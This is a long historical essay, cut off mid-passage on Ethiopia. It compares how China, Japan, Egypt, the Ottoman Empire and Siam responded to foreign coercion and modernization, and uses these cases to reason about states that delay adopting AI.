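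Creditors could then put pressure on China without sending ships. In the early 1920s France wanted its share of the Boxer indemnity paid in gold because the paper franc had lost much of its value. Chang and Kao describe two threats that France considered. It could refuse to ratify a new treaty on Chinese customs duties, or the foreign diplomats could tell the banks holding China's customs revenue to withhold it. China did not recover the right to set its own tariffs until 1930, 88 years after the Treaty of Nanjing.

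### How much of China's weakness the treaties explain

Several findings count against blaming the treaties for everything that went wrong in China. The foreign-run customs service, which European pressure had forced on the Qing, collected duties more regularly than before and sent the money to Beijing instead of the provinces. This gave the central government a dependable income for its army until creditors took most of the benefit. Zurndorfer also notes that imported manufactures hardly reached local markets in the interior, so low tariffs probably did less damage to Chinese producers than one might expect. The economists Keller and Shiue find that Western influence brought significant economic benefits to areas far beyond the treaty ports.

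China owed little abroad before 1894, so indemnities cannot be the main reason its reforms in the previous three decades were so limited. Guan, Karaman and colleagues (2025), in *The Century of State Failure*, reconstruct Chinese tax revenue and public debt from 1850 to 1949 and attribute the state's persistent weakness to the central government's failure to gain a monopoly on the use of force. The later indemnities worsened that weakness when the court had finally begun to plan larger reforms.

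On the three tests, the treaties clearly ended China's freedom from coercion, their effect on its prosperity is disputed, and China survived as an independent state. The foreign powers had an interest in its survival because a collapsed government could not pay them.

### Egypt, which had modernized

Egypt adopted European methods early and on a large scale, and stronger states coerced it anyway. It was legally a province of the Ottoman Empire, but Muhammad Ali, its governor from 1805, ran it almost as a separate state. He conscripted peasants into an army trained on European lines and built arms factories, textile mills and a naval shipyard. He relied heavily on monopolies to pay for them: his government bought cotton and other crops from farmers at low fixed prices and sold them abroad at a profit. By 1833 his army had taken Syria from the sultan, and in 1839 it defeated the Ottoman army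 again.

The first blow to this system was a trade convention that the sultan signed with Britain in 1838. It abolished monopolies throughout the empire and set duties for British merchants at 5% on imports and 12% on exports. Britain got these terms without using force, because the sultan needed its protection against Muhammad Ali. If Egypt complied, Muhammad Ali would lose much of the income that paid for his army. The Ottomans, who were about to begin a major programme of reform, could also no longer raise import duties without foreign consent.

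In July 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed with the sultan that Muhammad Ali must withdraw from most of Syria. He refused, hoping for French help that never arrived. British and Austrian ships bombarded Beirut and Acre, and he gave in. In 1841 the sultan granted his family the hereditary right to govern Egypt, but limited its army, which had recently numbered well over 100,000, to 18,000 men in peacetime. Egypt could no longer build warships without the sultan's permission, and the convention of 1838 now applied there.

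The settlement took away the main customer of Egypt's factories, many of which then closed. Historians disagree about how much of the decline the settlement caused. Egypt also had little fuel and had to import its machinery, and some factories were already doing badly. The effect on Egypt's military power is much clearer, since no later ruler could threaten the Ottoman Empire as Muhammad Ali had.

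His successors continued to modernize, increasingly with borrowed money. Under Ismail, who ruled from 1863 to 1879, Egypt extended its railways and irrigation canals and opened the Suez Canal. Its foreign debt rose from a few million pounds to about £90 million. Ismail sold his shares in the canal company to the British government in 1875 for about £4 million, but suspended debt payments the next year. European creditors then obtained a commission that received certain Egyptian taxes directly, and a British and a French official began supervising the government's income and spending. When Ismail tried to free himself from this control, the European powers had the sultan depose him. A settlement in 1880 reserved about half of Egypt's revenue for its creditors.

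The cuts that followed fell partly on the army. Officers led by Colonel Ahmad Urabi protested, won wide support among Egyptians who resented foreign control, and by early 1882 dominated the government. In July the British fleet bombarded Alexandria, and in September a British army defeated Urabi and occupied the country. The last British troops left in 1956. Historians still argue over whether Britain acted mainly to protect its bondholders or the Suez Canal, its shortest sea route to India.

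Much of Ismail's programme was dependent adoption, because the credit and many of the machines and engineers came from abroad. The railways could not easily be taken back, but the loans gave foreign governments a reason and a way to intervene. Egypt might have been safer if it had modernized more slowly with its own money. But Muhammad Ali had mostly avoided foreign debt, and the powers still forced him to shrink his army.

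### Did coercion help the reformers?

Defeat also helped people who wanted change, because it discredited the existing policy more effectively than argument could. In Japan, the shogunate's concessions made it look weak and turned several domains against it. Satsuma and Choshu, which had both come under Western bombardment, bought Western weapons and in 1868 joined two other domains in overthrowing the shogunate. They had fought under anti-foreign slogans, but dropped them once in power and began the Meiji reforms. Koyama and colleagues add that the shogunate had already started to build a modern navy and had approved Japan's first railway, so the bombardments do not fully explain Japan's modernization.

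In China, too, defeat led to reform. The government began building arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s, after the second war with Britain, and considered much broader reforms after losing to Japan. But by then it had little money of its own. Zurndorfer describes how the court planned a modern army of some 36 divisions and borrowed from foreign banks to pay for it. To repay the loans, the court demanded more revenue from the provinces, whose leaders resisted, and the conflict helped bring down the dynasty in 1911.

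Coercion therefore seems to have helped reformers most when it humiliated the government without bankrupting it. Japan lost control of its tariffs but paid only small indemnities, whereas China's reformers won the argument just as the country faced its largest indemnities. Egypt's occupation gave nationalist officers a good argument but left them without a government through which to act on it. Even in Japan, the shogunate fell before it could benefit. A ruler who expects outside pressure to bring useful reforms may be right, but may well lose power to the people who carry them out.

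The selection of cases also makes coercion look more useful than it was. Japan's case is famous because the country recovered, but Korea faced similar demands from Japan and lost its independence within 35 years.

### What the coercers wanted

The stronger states mostly demanded things other than the adoption of technology. Britain wanted access to Chinese markets and compensation for its merchants, and Russia wanted land. The United States wanted trade and a place for its ships to stop. Japan wanted influence in Korea at China's expense. In 1840 Britain wanted to preserve the Ottoman Empire as a barrier to Russia, and Muhammad Ali's modern army threatened the empire.

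None of these states was attacked for refusing to use steam engines or modern rifles. China is a good test because it openly rejected a major technology, the railway. A British firm built the country's first working line, about 15 kilometres long, near Shanghai without proper permission. The Chinese government bought the line, and Koyama and colleagues report that it was then torn down in 1877 amid local unrest. Britain did not go to war over it. For years afterwards China built almost no railways, and no foreign power used force to change that.

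Refusing a technology also left a state weaker, so others could impose unrelated demands with little force. The British force that defeated China in 1842 was small, and Perry did not have to fight Japan at all. Once a state had lost, the victors' terms could also end its refusal of technology. After the war of 1894–95, foreigners gained the right to set up factories in China's treaty ports, and then to build railways and open mines in one part of the country after another, so much of the technology that arrived belonged to foreigners.

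New technology could also give other states new reasons to make demands. Steamships needed coal on long voyages, which is why Fillmore asked Japan for it in his letter, and Japan's closed ports hindered American shipping in a way they had not in the age of sail. Similarly, states that adopt AI may want minerals, electricity or market access from a country that declines it, and that country may be too weak to refuse. This is a greater risk than an attack over the refusal to adopt AI, which is unlikely.

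## Why Japan's reforms succeeded while China's and the Ottoman Empire's fell short

Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire all tried defensive modernization, but by 1895 Japan had done far better than the other two. It had just defeated China and had won Britain's agreement to give up its consular courts in Japanese ports. China was borrowing from European lenders to pay the war indemnity, and an administration run by foreign creditors was collecting some of the Ottoman government's taxes. The reasons for this difference matter to any state that declines a technology expecting to adopt it later, because that state is counting on being able to reform as Japan did.

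### What Japan changed after 1868

Like the shoguns before it, the new Meiji government had no national army or treasury. In 1869 the lords of the domains formally handed their land and people to the emperor but stayed on as governors. *Reflections on the Comparative Study of Modernization in China and Japan* (Smith, 1976) compares military reform in the two countries and emphasizes the Imperial Guard, which the Japanese government formed in 1871 with French advice. Smith argues that the Guard made it possible to abolish the domains that same year. Officials appointed in Tokyo took over the prefectures that replaced them.

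The government then needed revenue. The treaties kept it from raising import duties, and it saw foreign loans as a danger, so it taxed land. Under the shoguns, villages had owed dues collectively, mostly in rice. From 1873, each owner owed a cash tax of 3% of the land's value. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, point out that this also weakened opposition. The new tax bypassed the village headmen, who had organized protests against the old dues, and most landholders gained from the change at the expense of small owners.

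Japan's 1872 education law set a goal of eight years of compulsory schooling. Conscription followed in 1873 and ended the samurai's position as a hereditary warrior class. Smith thinks army service also gave ordinary men a sense of belonging to a nation and made social rank matter less.

Many Japanese hated these reforms. In 1873 and 1874 peasants rose against the land tax, the schools and conscription, and some uprisings that decade involved as many as 100,000 farmers. Koyama and colleagues report a rumour in several prefectures that the government was draining people's blood and sending it down the new telegraph lines to foreigners who drank it. Samurai rebelled over the loss of their stipends and their right to carry swords. In 1877 Saigo Takamori, one of the government's founders, led tens of thousands of them against it in the Satsuma Rebellion, which lasted about seven months.

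The government put down every rising and often executed the leaders, but it also made concessions. It cut the land tax to 2.5% in 1877 and compulsory schooling to three years in 1880. After the conscripts beat the samurai, no armed group in Japan could block further reform.

### What China changed, and what it left alone

China's Self-Strengthening Movement began in the 1860s and concentrated on weapons, ships and technical training. Elman (2004), in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, argues that China's later defeat by Japan has led people to underrate the movement. In 1872 the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai built a warship with 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns. The largest wooden warships from Japan's Yokosuka dockyard, finished in 1887–88, had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns. Jiangnan had built five iron-hulled warships before 1875, more than a decade before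 Japan completed its first iron gunboats. The navy yard at Fuzhou launched fifteen ships between 1869 and 1874 and sent its best graduates to study in Britain and France.

China was therefore ahead of Japan in shipbuilding for a time, but European yards were moving to ironclads and then to steel, and Chinese yards could not keep up. One reason was how China funded them. The Fuzhou yard was supposed to receive 600,000 taels a year, but after 1880 the local customs office regularly paid less, and by 1895 it was paying under 200,000. The yard's budget included nothing for inflation or new machinery. In the 23 years after 1874, the yard completed only 19 ships.

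Technical training also had to compete with an older route to success. Until 1905, China chose its officials through examinations in the Confucian classics. Students at the Jiangnan Arsenal's school therefore practised examination essays alongside algebra and mechanics, hoping to enter the civil service.

The Qing court had no equivalent of Japan's land tax, conscription or national school system before the 1900s. Haym and Motin write that the court was wary of raising the land tax because it expected revolts, and because local officials might keep the money and grow more powerful. When the state did increase taxes after the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1850 to 1864, provincial administrators undid part of the increase with informal reductions.

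The rebellion had also forced the court to let provincial leaders raise armies that answered to them. Most soldiers, according to Smith, were illiterate and had little sense of belonging to a nation, and even in the newer armies family and local ties often counted for more than skill.

### The Ottoman Empire's longer attempt

The Ottoman Empire began military reform decades before Japan or China. Sultan Selim III came to the throne in 1789, during a losing war with Russia and Austria. In the 1790s he created the New Order army, with European drill and instructors and its own treasury, and by 1806 it had more than 20,000 men. But he also kept the Janissaries, the empire's old standing infantry. Many Janissaries had become craftsmen and shopkeepers who still drew military pay, and they had allies among religious scholars and provincial notables.

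In May 1807, auxiliary troops in the forts along the Bosphorus mutinied against orders to adopt the new uniforms, and the Janissaries joined them. Selim disbanded the New Order army to save his throne, but the rebels deposed him anyway.

Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, waited until 1826 to create another new force. When the Janissaries rebelled against it, his artillery shelled their barracks and he abolished the corps. This removed the main obstacle to reform but left him without an experienced army. He lost to Russia in 1828–29 and to Muhammad Ali's Egyptian troops in 1832. A government that needs a new army to face foreign enemies may first have to fight its old one, and those enemies may attack before the new army is ready.

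The Tanzimat, or "reorganization", was a broader set of reforms that began in 1839. The opening edict promised security of life and property, regular conscription and an end to tax farming, in which private contractors bought the right to collect taxes. The government sent salaried collectors to the provinces in 1840, but revenue fell, and the government returned to tax farming within about two years. Conscription fell almost entirely on Muslims, because Christians and Jews paid a tax instead. The Tanzimat did produce new law codes, state schools and a larger civil service. But the government began borrowing abroad in 1854, defaulted in 1875, and from 1881 had to let its creditors collect several of its taxes.

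Haym and Motin judge that by 1839 it was too late to salvage the Ottoman Empire's position. They may be right about its rank among the powers, but the empire survived for another 83 years.

### The war of 1894–95

China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894. In September the Japanese army took Pyongyang, and a day or so later the Japanese navy defeated China's northern fleet near the mouth of the Yalu River. Japan captured the naval base at Port Arthur in November, and the fleet's remaining ships surrendered at Weihaiwei in February 1895.

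China lost on land mainly because Japanese officers and men were better trained and outnumbered the Chinese at the major battles, according to the historian Allen Fung, whose work Elman summarizes. Fung found that Chinese armies were well equipped early in the war and that their field commanders were not incompetent. China had roughly ten times Japan's population, so its smaller numbers in battle were a failure of mobilization. Japan, by contrast, had had a general staff since 1878, and by 1893, according to Smith, its sixteen military schools were teaching more than 2,600 students a year.

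Equipment mattered more at sea. Japan's ships were newer and faster and had quicker-firing guns, although China's two largest battleships, built in Germany, were heavier than any Japanese ship. Japanese crews were again better trained. China's northern fleet also fought almost alone, because the southern squadrons largely stayed out of the war. Ten years earlier, in a war with France, the Fuzhou fleet had also fought alone and lost.

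The war therefore tested training, recruitment and central command, which China had left unreformed. It was a much less fair test of the arsenals. Elman shows that after 1895 both Chinese and foreign observers came to regard thirty years of technical work as worthless. That judgement also influenced later writers on why China "failed", who often look for faults that would make the defeat seem inevitable.

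### A model of size and distance

Koyama and colleagues trace the difference between Japan and China to their size and to how many directions they were threatened from. In their model, a country is a line of length *L* with people spread evenly along it, and each unit of length yields taxable income *y*. Foreign threats can arrive at either end. A threat of strength Λ (lambda) does Λ damage at the border, and the damage falls by α (alpha) for each unit of distance inland.

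A government chooses where on the line to put its capital and how much state capacity, *M*, to build there. Capacity falls by β (beta) for every unit of distance from the capital, and it stops a threat at any point where it is at least as large as the threat's remaining damage. Building it costs *m*<sub>0</sub> + θ*M*², where θ (theta) is a constant, so each additional unit costs more than the last. If an unbroken stretch longer than δ (delta) is unprotected, the people there revolt and the government falls. The country has either one government or two that each tax and defend half of it. In the numerical example, a government that spends more than it collects also collapses.

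In that example, Japan has length 2, for its two main regions, and China has length 18, for its eighteen core provinces. The other values are *m*<sub>0</sub> = 10, θ = 0.1, α = 4, β = 8, δ = 0.4 and *y* = 10.

A government can ignore a threat of strength up to αδ, or 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, because such a threat fades to nothing within 0.4 of the border, the longest stretch that can go unprotected without a revolt. The government must defend against any stronger threat.

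In the model, a divided Japan cannot afford to defend against a threat of 5 at each end of the country, but a united Japan can. Each half collects 10 and spends 10 on fixed costs, so it only breaks even in peacetime. When the threat at its border, Λ, exceeds 1.6, it has to build Λ − 1.6 of capacity and runs a deficit. At a threat of 5, each half needs 3.4 of capacity, which costs an extra 0.1 × 3.4², or about 1.2. A single government would collect 20 and pay the fixed cost only once. It would need 8.2 of capacity at the centre, so it would spend about 16.7 in total and have 3.3 left over.

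China began with one serious threat, from the steppe nomads in the north, which has a size of 20 in the example. United China puts its capital near the northern border, much as the real China did with Beijing, and builds 20 − 1.6 = 18.4 of capacity. It collects 180, spends 10 + 0.1 × 18.4², or about 44, and keeps a surplus of about 136.

Then Western navies arrive at the other end. Once this second threat passes 1.6, a single government has to defend both borders from one capital, which requires

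*M* = (Λ<sub>l</sub> + Λ<sub>r</sub>)/2 + β*L*/2 − (α + β)δ,

where Λ<sub>l</sub> and Λ<sub>r</sub> are the threats at the left and right ends. With threats of 20 and 1.6, this is 10.8 + 72 − 4.8 = 78. Distance accounts for nearly all of it. The best site for the capital is 9.75 units from the far point that it must protect, and capacity fades by 8 with each unit. The cost is 10 + 0.1 × 78², or about 618, so the surplus of 136 turns into a deficit of about 438. Two governments, each with a capital near its own border, would avoid this.

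| Country | Governments | Threats at the two ends | Revenue | Spending | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | two | 5 and 5 | 20 | 22.3 | −2.3 |
| Japan | one | 5 and 5 | 20 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| China | one | 20 and 0 | 180 | 43.9 | 136.1 |
| China | one | 20 and just over 1.6 | 180 | 618.4 | −438.4 |
| China | two | 20 and just over 1.6 | 180 | 53.9 | 126.1 |

The same dangers that push a small country to unite therefore push a large one to divide.

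### Why reform pays in middle-sized states

In the model, economic reform raises income *y* from 10 to either 15 or 30. Reform also creates losers who resist it, so a government can carry it out only if it has at least a little capacity (0.1) everywhere it rules.

United Japan, which has to defend both ends of a short line, already has that, so reform costs it nothing extra. Reform also makes the country safer. Without it, united Japan runs out of money once the threats at each end exceed 6.8. By the same formulas, reform raises that limit to about 10.9 if income reaches 15, and to about 19.2 if income reaches 30.

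In a divided China, the northern government rules 9 units, but its capacity runs out less than 3 units from the border. To reform, it would have to raise *M* from 18.4 to about 43.7, at an extra cost of about 157. It would collect only 45 more if income rose to 15, which is less than the cost, but 180 more if income rose to 30, which would make reform worthwhile. Chinese officials who opposed reform may therefore have recognised the danger but expected smaller gains from reform than its supporters did.

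At the other extreme, a state with a territory of length 0.5 would collect 5 in revenue, or 7.5 after a modest reform, and could not cover its fixed costs of 10 in either case. Koyama and colleagues put Korea and Vietnam nearer this end of the scale. States in the middle have both the means to reform and the strongest reason to do it.

Some of the history fits the model well. In 1874 Qing statesmen argued over whether to give priority to the land frontier with Russia or to the coast. The court later made two provincial viceroys responsible for the northern and southern seas, and they did much of the naval building. Japan's revolts also fit, because in the model people resist reform everywhere and the outcome depends on whether the government can reach them, as the Meiji government could. Putting down revolts was still expensive despite Japan's small territory. The Satsuma Rebellion alone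 cost the government most of a year's revenue.

The size of China's deficit depends heavily on the assumption that each government has only one base. A real government can keep a second army and a second fleet far from the capital. If the model allowed that, united China could defend itself about as cheaply as two governments could. The real difficulty was getting distant commanders to obey and to help one another, as the fleets failed to do in 1884 and 1894. Koyama and colleagues recognize this problem but leave it out of their calculations. They chose their numbers to make the example clear, not to match historical budgets.

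Power began to move from Beijing to the provinces in the 1850s because of the Taiping Rebellion, a domestic revolt. China might therefore have become less centralized even if no Western fleet had come.

### Long dominance and late recognition

Haym and Motin think that, given its geography, China should have felt the danger before Japan, because China had long land borders with expanding empires while the sea protected Japan. This is a good objection to the idea that the most threatened state reforms fastest. It has less force against the model of Koyama and colleagues, in which threats from several sides make reform harder for a large country.

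They attribute the difference to embeddedness, their term for how firmly a state's existing practices have taken root. A state that has dominated its region for a long time has good evidence that its methods work. Its leaders see defeats as temporary setbacks, and officials whose careers depend on the old system defend it. A state with a long history of weakness has less to be proud of and reforms sooner. Reform succeeds quickly only if both the leaders and the officials and soldiers who must carry it out see the need for it.

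China had been the strongest state in Asia for centuries. In the 1860s the prevailing conservative view was that it could defeat the Europeans if it wished to and had merely shown restraint. The Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the court for most of the period from 1861 to 1908, did not allow railways to develop until 1889. In 1898 the young emperor announced sweeping reforms, but a conservative coup ended them within months. Cixi herself called for fundamental change only after foreign armies had occupied Beijing in 1900. Japan's new rulers, by contrast, had the emperor promise in 1868 to seek knowledge "throughout the world".

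Resistance inside Japan is harder for this theory to explain. Haym and Motin predict that Japanese leaders and elites would give up the old ways and accept reform within a few years. But thousands of samurai, who were part of the elite, took up arms against the government. Peasants also revolted, but they were not part of the elite, so their revolts do not contradict the prediction. Japan's leaders were not especially quick to see the need for reform either. Scholars urged the shogunate to centralize in the late eighteenth century, but its leaders took about fifty years to recognize that fundamental reform was needed, and they changed little before Perry arrived.

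By the last decade of Qing rule, the court no longer doubted that it had to change. It abolished the classical examinations in 1905, set up European-style ministries in 1906 and promised a national assembly for 1916, but the dynasty fell in 1911–12. Haym and Motin blame officials who were still reluctant to give up old traditions. But whatever officials believed, the reforms themselves weakened the government. Haym and Motin also report that the examinations had been one of the court's few holds over local elites, who had less reason to please Beijing after 1905. The new provincial assemblies, also part of the reforms, then joined the revolt.

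### Was the Chinese state too weak?

Pseudoerasmus, an anonymous economic-history blogger, argues in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence* that state capacity is overrated as a cause of that divergence. The objection is to an earlier paper by Sng and Moriguchi, which held that China's size made tax collectors hard to supervise and so kept taxes low, but it also bears on their later model. By late 1860 the Qing emperor had fled, foreign troops had occupied and partly burnt his capital, and the Taiping rebels held Nanjing. Yet the dynasty recovered and defeated several large rebellions, while the Tokugawa shogunate fell within about a decade of opening its ports. Customs duties also raised Chinese revenue after 1850, and late in the century it matched its early eighteenth-century peak in real terms, though not per person.

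On this view, the main difference was that a substantial part of Japan's elite was ready for radical change earlier. Pseudoerasmus does not know why, but suspects that Japan's divisions helped. Lords who had lost the civil war of 1600 kept their lands and soldiers, and their successors led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. China had been unified for so long that it had no comparable centres of opposition.

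Pseudoerasmus's evidence shows that the Qing state could survive a crisis, not that it could tax, school and conscript its whole population. It had defeated the Taiping partly by handing military power to the provinces. The blogger also notes that the lower Yangzi region around Shanghai grew about as fast as Japan between the world wars, under governments with little control. This is good evidence that a region can prosper without a strong state, but not that it can protect itself, since Japan invaded the lower Yangzi in 1937.

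The elite's readiness does not fully explain Japan's success either, because the elite was divided. Saigo and other leading officials left the government in 1873 in a dispute over whether to invade Korea, and the reformers who stayed later had to defeat him in battle.

Smith helps to separate these causes by comparing China's military reforms of 1860–95 with Japan's of 1853–68, before the Meiji government existed. He finds them much alike. In both countries, central and local authorities hired foreign instructors without coordinating, and both had trouble with money, language, mismatched weapons and foreign interference. Smith judges that Japan's early reforms were no more effective than China's. In 1867 Japan was already compact, literate by the standards of the time and used to being weaker than China, so none of these advantages was sufficient by itself. The change soon afterwards was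 in Japan's government.

Smith concludes that success depended on a lasting sense of crisis and on a central government that led the reforms and used foreign help systematically. The Qing rulers had a reason not to lead reform centrally. They were Manchus, a small minority in China, and had stayed in power for two centuries by balancing separate armies against one another. A single national army would have fought Japan better but might have overthrown them. They took the first concrete steps to dismantle their hereditary Manchu forces only in 1907, and soon reversed those steps.

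The Ottoman sultans had a similar problem with the Janissaries. In both empires an old dynasty was trying to reform the institutions it depended on. Japan's reformers had come to power by destroying the old regime, so they had much less to protect. This also fits the revolts of the 1870s, when the government fought the class its own leaders came from.

### Choosing among foreign suppliers

All three countries needed foreign officers, engineers and weapons, which gave the supplying governments a way to interfere. A supplier with no competitors could demand command of the troops it trained, privileges for its companies or security for its loans. When several suppliers could provide much the same thing, a country could refuse such terms and turn to another supplier.

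Japan could choose among foreign powers for military help. In the 1860s France trained the shogun's troops at Yokohama and helped build the Yokosuka dockyard, while British merchants sold arms to his opponents. The shogunate had pledged the dockyard to a French bank. In 1868 the new government borrowed from a British bank to pay off the debt and took full control of the yard. It then modelled its navy on Britain's and its army on France's. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, German methods looked better, and Japan adopted a German-style general staff in 1878 and received a German military mission in 1885. It hired foreigners on contract at its own expense and replaced them with Japanese who had studied abroad. By the early 1890s, according to Smith, it no longer needed foreign military assistance.

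China could choose too, and sometimes refused bad terms. In 1863 it sent back a flotilla it had bought through a British agent, because the British commander would take orders only through that agent. But no central authority compared suppliers' offers and settled on one standard for the whole country, so competition among suppliers was of limited use to China. Fuzhou relied on the French and the Jiangnan Arsenal on the British and Americans, while Li Hongzhang, the most powerful reforming official, came to prefer German guns. Elman reports that some Qing officials later accused France of deliberately supplying them with obsolete designs.

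The Ottoman government had several possible suppliers as well. *The Impact of German Officers on Military Modernization* (Nurdun, 2024) describes how German officers brought new tactics, training and organization to the army under Sultan Abdülhamid II, who ruled from 1876 to 1909. But the empire owed large sums abroad and often depended on other powers for protection against Russia, so it was much less free than Japan to offend them.

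Japan's choices had political effects even without formal conditions. Smith cites the historian Ernst Presseisen, who held that the army stayed under civilian control as long as French influence prevailed, and that Japan's command structure and constitution then followed the German style. The German-style general staff did not answer to the civilian cabinet, which later made it hard for governments to restrain the army.

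Foreign weapons and training also helped the Meiji government defeat its domestic opponents. But they cannot explain why it won power, because the shogunate had French instructors and still lost.

### What three cases can establish

With only China and Japan to compare, nobody can measure how much each cause contributed. China was larger than Japan, had dominated its region for longer, faced threats from more sides and had a ruling dynasty that many of its subjects regarded as foreign. It had also just been through one of the deadliest civil wars in history. Each of these differences would be expected to make reform harder in China, so the contrast is consistent with almost any of the explanations. The Ottoman Empire helps less than it might in separating them, because it was also large, formerly dominant and surrounded by rivals. A better test would be a large state with no history of dominance,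 or a small one that had long been powerful.

The cases can rule out some simple explanations. Selim III saw the need for a new army some sixty years before Perry reached Japan, so early recognition by a ruler is not enough. China's shipyards were ahead of Japan's in the 1870s, so early possession of the technology is not enough either. Japan reformed despite considerable popular resistance, so such resistance does not make reform impossible. Muhammad Ali's Egypt reformed quickly and on a large scale until a coalition of great powers forced it to disarm, so even a capable reformer needs enough time without interference from its rivals. No foreign power attacked Japan in the about 26 years between the fall of the shogunate and the war with China.

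The historian Paul Cohen objected to judging China against Japan at all, because the two countries started from different points and both did well compared with the rest of the world. Smith replies that China's own reformers made that comparison. In 1872 Li Hongzhang was already writing with alarm about the factories and steamships of Japan, which he called "just a small nation". Li had reason to compare the two countries, since Japan was becoming one of China's rivals.

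For a state that plans to adopt AI later, Japan is evidence that catching up after a long refusal is possible, but not that most countries can do it. Japan also caught up while foreign governments and companies were competing to sell it what it needed.

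## How weaker states kept their independence without catching up

Most of the states that fell behind Europe in the nineteenth century never caught up as Japan did. Some disappeared, but Siam kept its independence throughout the colonial period without an army that could fight a great power, and Ethiopia stayed independent for forty years after defeating Italy. These cases are evidence that Waltz's claim about elimination does not hold in full.

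### How often states have died

In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied when and why states have disappeared since 1816. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, so China under the unequal treaties counts as alive because it still ran its own diplomacy. A state can die by conquest, long occupation, merging with others or breaking up, and Fazal's main tests concern the violent deaths.

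Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on Fazal's article, lists 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. Fazal revised the list of states for a later book, and by that count 66 of 207 had died by 2000, most of them violently, as Linda Kinstler (2026) reports in the Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות*.

The risk of a state disappearing was once substantial. According to Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as now. With roughly 65 states at a time, each had about a 0.5% chance of disappearing in a given year, about 10% over twenty years, and nearly 50% over the whole 130 years. A government could therefore neglect its defences for a generation and probably survive, as Dafoe's argument about scale would suggest.

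To find out which states were most at risk, Fazal used event history analysis, a method that medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. Her version, the Cox model, has the form

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × exp(*b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard, the risk that a state that has survived to time *t* dies then, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the hazard for a state whose characteristics *x* are all zero. Each one-unit increase in a characteristic multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*), the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means twice the risk, and a ratio below 1 means that the characteristic is associated with lower risk.

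Fazal found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, that violent state death almost ceased after 1945, and that a state's power was only tenuously related to its survival. Knowt gives hazard ratios for violent death of about 2.4 for buffer states and 0.06 for the years after 1945. If a non-buffer state before 1945 had a 0.4% risk of violent death each year, its risk over fifty years would be 18%. At these ratios, the fifty-year risk would be 38% for a buffer state before 1945 and about 1% for a non-buffer state after 1945.

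The weak effect of power is the most encouraging result for a state that expects to fall behind, but it may partly reflect the limits of the data. Fazal measured power with the same kind of data as Milner and Solstad. An index built from such data ranks China well above Japan in 1894, because it measures how much a country has, not how well its army fights. It also compares each state with the whole world, but a state's safety depends more on how it compares with its neighbours. And with only 35 violent state deaths, even a real effect might be hard to detect.

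### Why a place between rivals is dangerous

Fazal argues that a buffer state between two rivals is not safe just because each would rather have a weak neighbour than a strong enemy on its border. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer state first and gain land, resources and a better position for attack. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, because no authority would punish a broken promise.

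Suppose a buffer state lies between two rivals, and each would lose 2 by conquering it and 10 if the other conquered it. Conquest is then worthwhile for either rival once it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to invade. Both can make this calculation, and each has more reason to invade because the other might. If the buffer state armed itself so that conquering it meant losing 6, the threshold would rise to 60%. A buffer state can therefore make itself safer without matching either rival, as long as it can increase what an invader would lose.

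The great powers, including Prussia, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, the kind of promise Fazal distrusts, and Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 to reach France. Poland shows that reform can come too late or even provoke an attack. Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of Poland in 1772. Poland adopted a new constitution in 1791 to strengthen its government, but Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided the rest.

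The same fear can arise between rivals separated by an ocean. The United States occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916, partly because it worried that Germany might gain a base in the Caribbean. Fazal does not code the country as a buffer, since her definition requires a state to lie between the rivals, but she treats the occupation as following the same logic.

### Siam

Siam, now Thailand, is the best-known buffer state that survived. Britain held Burma to its west and much of Malaya to its south, and France was conquering Indochina to its east. In 1855, without a war, Siam signed an unequal treaty with Britain that limited import duties to 3% and let a British consul try British subjects.

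France used force in 1893, when it claimed the land east of the Mekong River. Siam had recently installed modern British guns in a fort below Bangkok, but two French warships fought their way past in less than an hour and anchored in the capital. King Chulalongkorn hoped for British help, but Britain advised him to accept the French terms, and Siam gave up most of what is now Laos.

In January 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into the Chao Phraya valley, the core of Siam, without the other's consent. Siam was not a party to the agreement. The agreement did not cover the outlying provinces, and Siam ceded more land in western Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return Siam recovered some authority over foreigners on its soil, and Britain lent it money for a railway.

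The promise of 1896 lasted because neither Britain nor France had much to gain from breaking it. British merchants already handled most of Siam's trade, and both governments preferred a gap between their colonies to a common border they would have to guard. Fazal's *State Death* allows for such exceptions, where something limits the neighbours' resources or their incentive to conquer. Siam was also lucky that Britain and France settled their colonial quarrels in 1904 instead of going to war over them.

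Adopting foreign methods helped Siam stay independent more by strengthening its government than by improving its weapons. From the 1890s Siam's Interior Ministry replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials, and telegraphs and railways brought distant provinces under Bangkok's control. King Chulalongkorn hired Belgians to advise on law, Danes to train police and Germans to build railways, which kept any one country from controlling his reforms. The reforms gave France and Britain a government that could keep order and carry out agreements, and left them fewer loosely held borderlands to claim, though they could not have stopped a French invasion. Siam probably survived mainly because of its geography and the limited aims of its neighbours, but its diplomats also helped by ceding outlying territory to keep the centre.

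### Ethiopia

Ethiopia needed its weapons to stay independent. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy's help in dealing with other powers, while the Italian text required it. Under the Italian version, Ethiopia would have lost control of its foreign policy and so, by Fazal's definition, would have ceased to be a state. Menelik renounced the treaty in 1893, and Italy later invaded from its colony of Eritrea.

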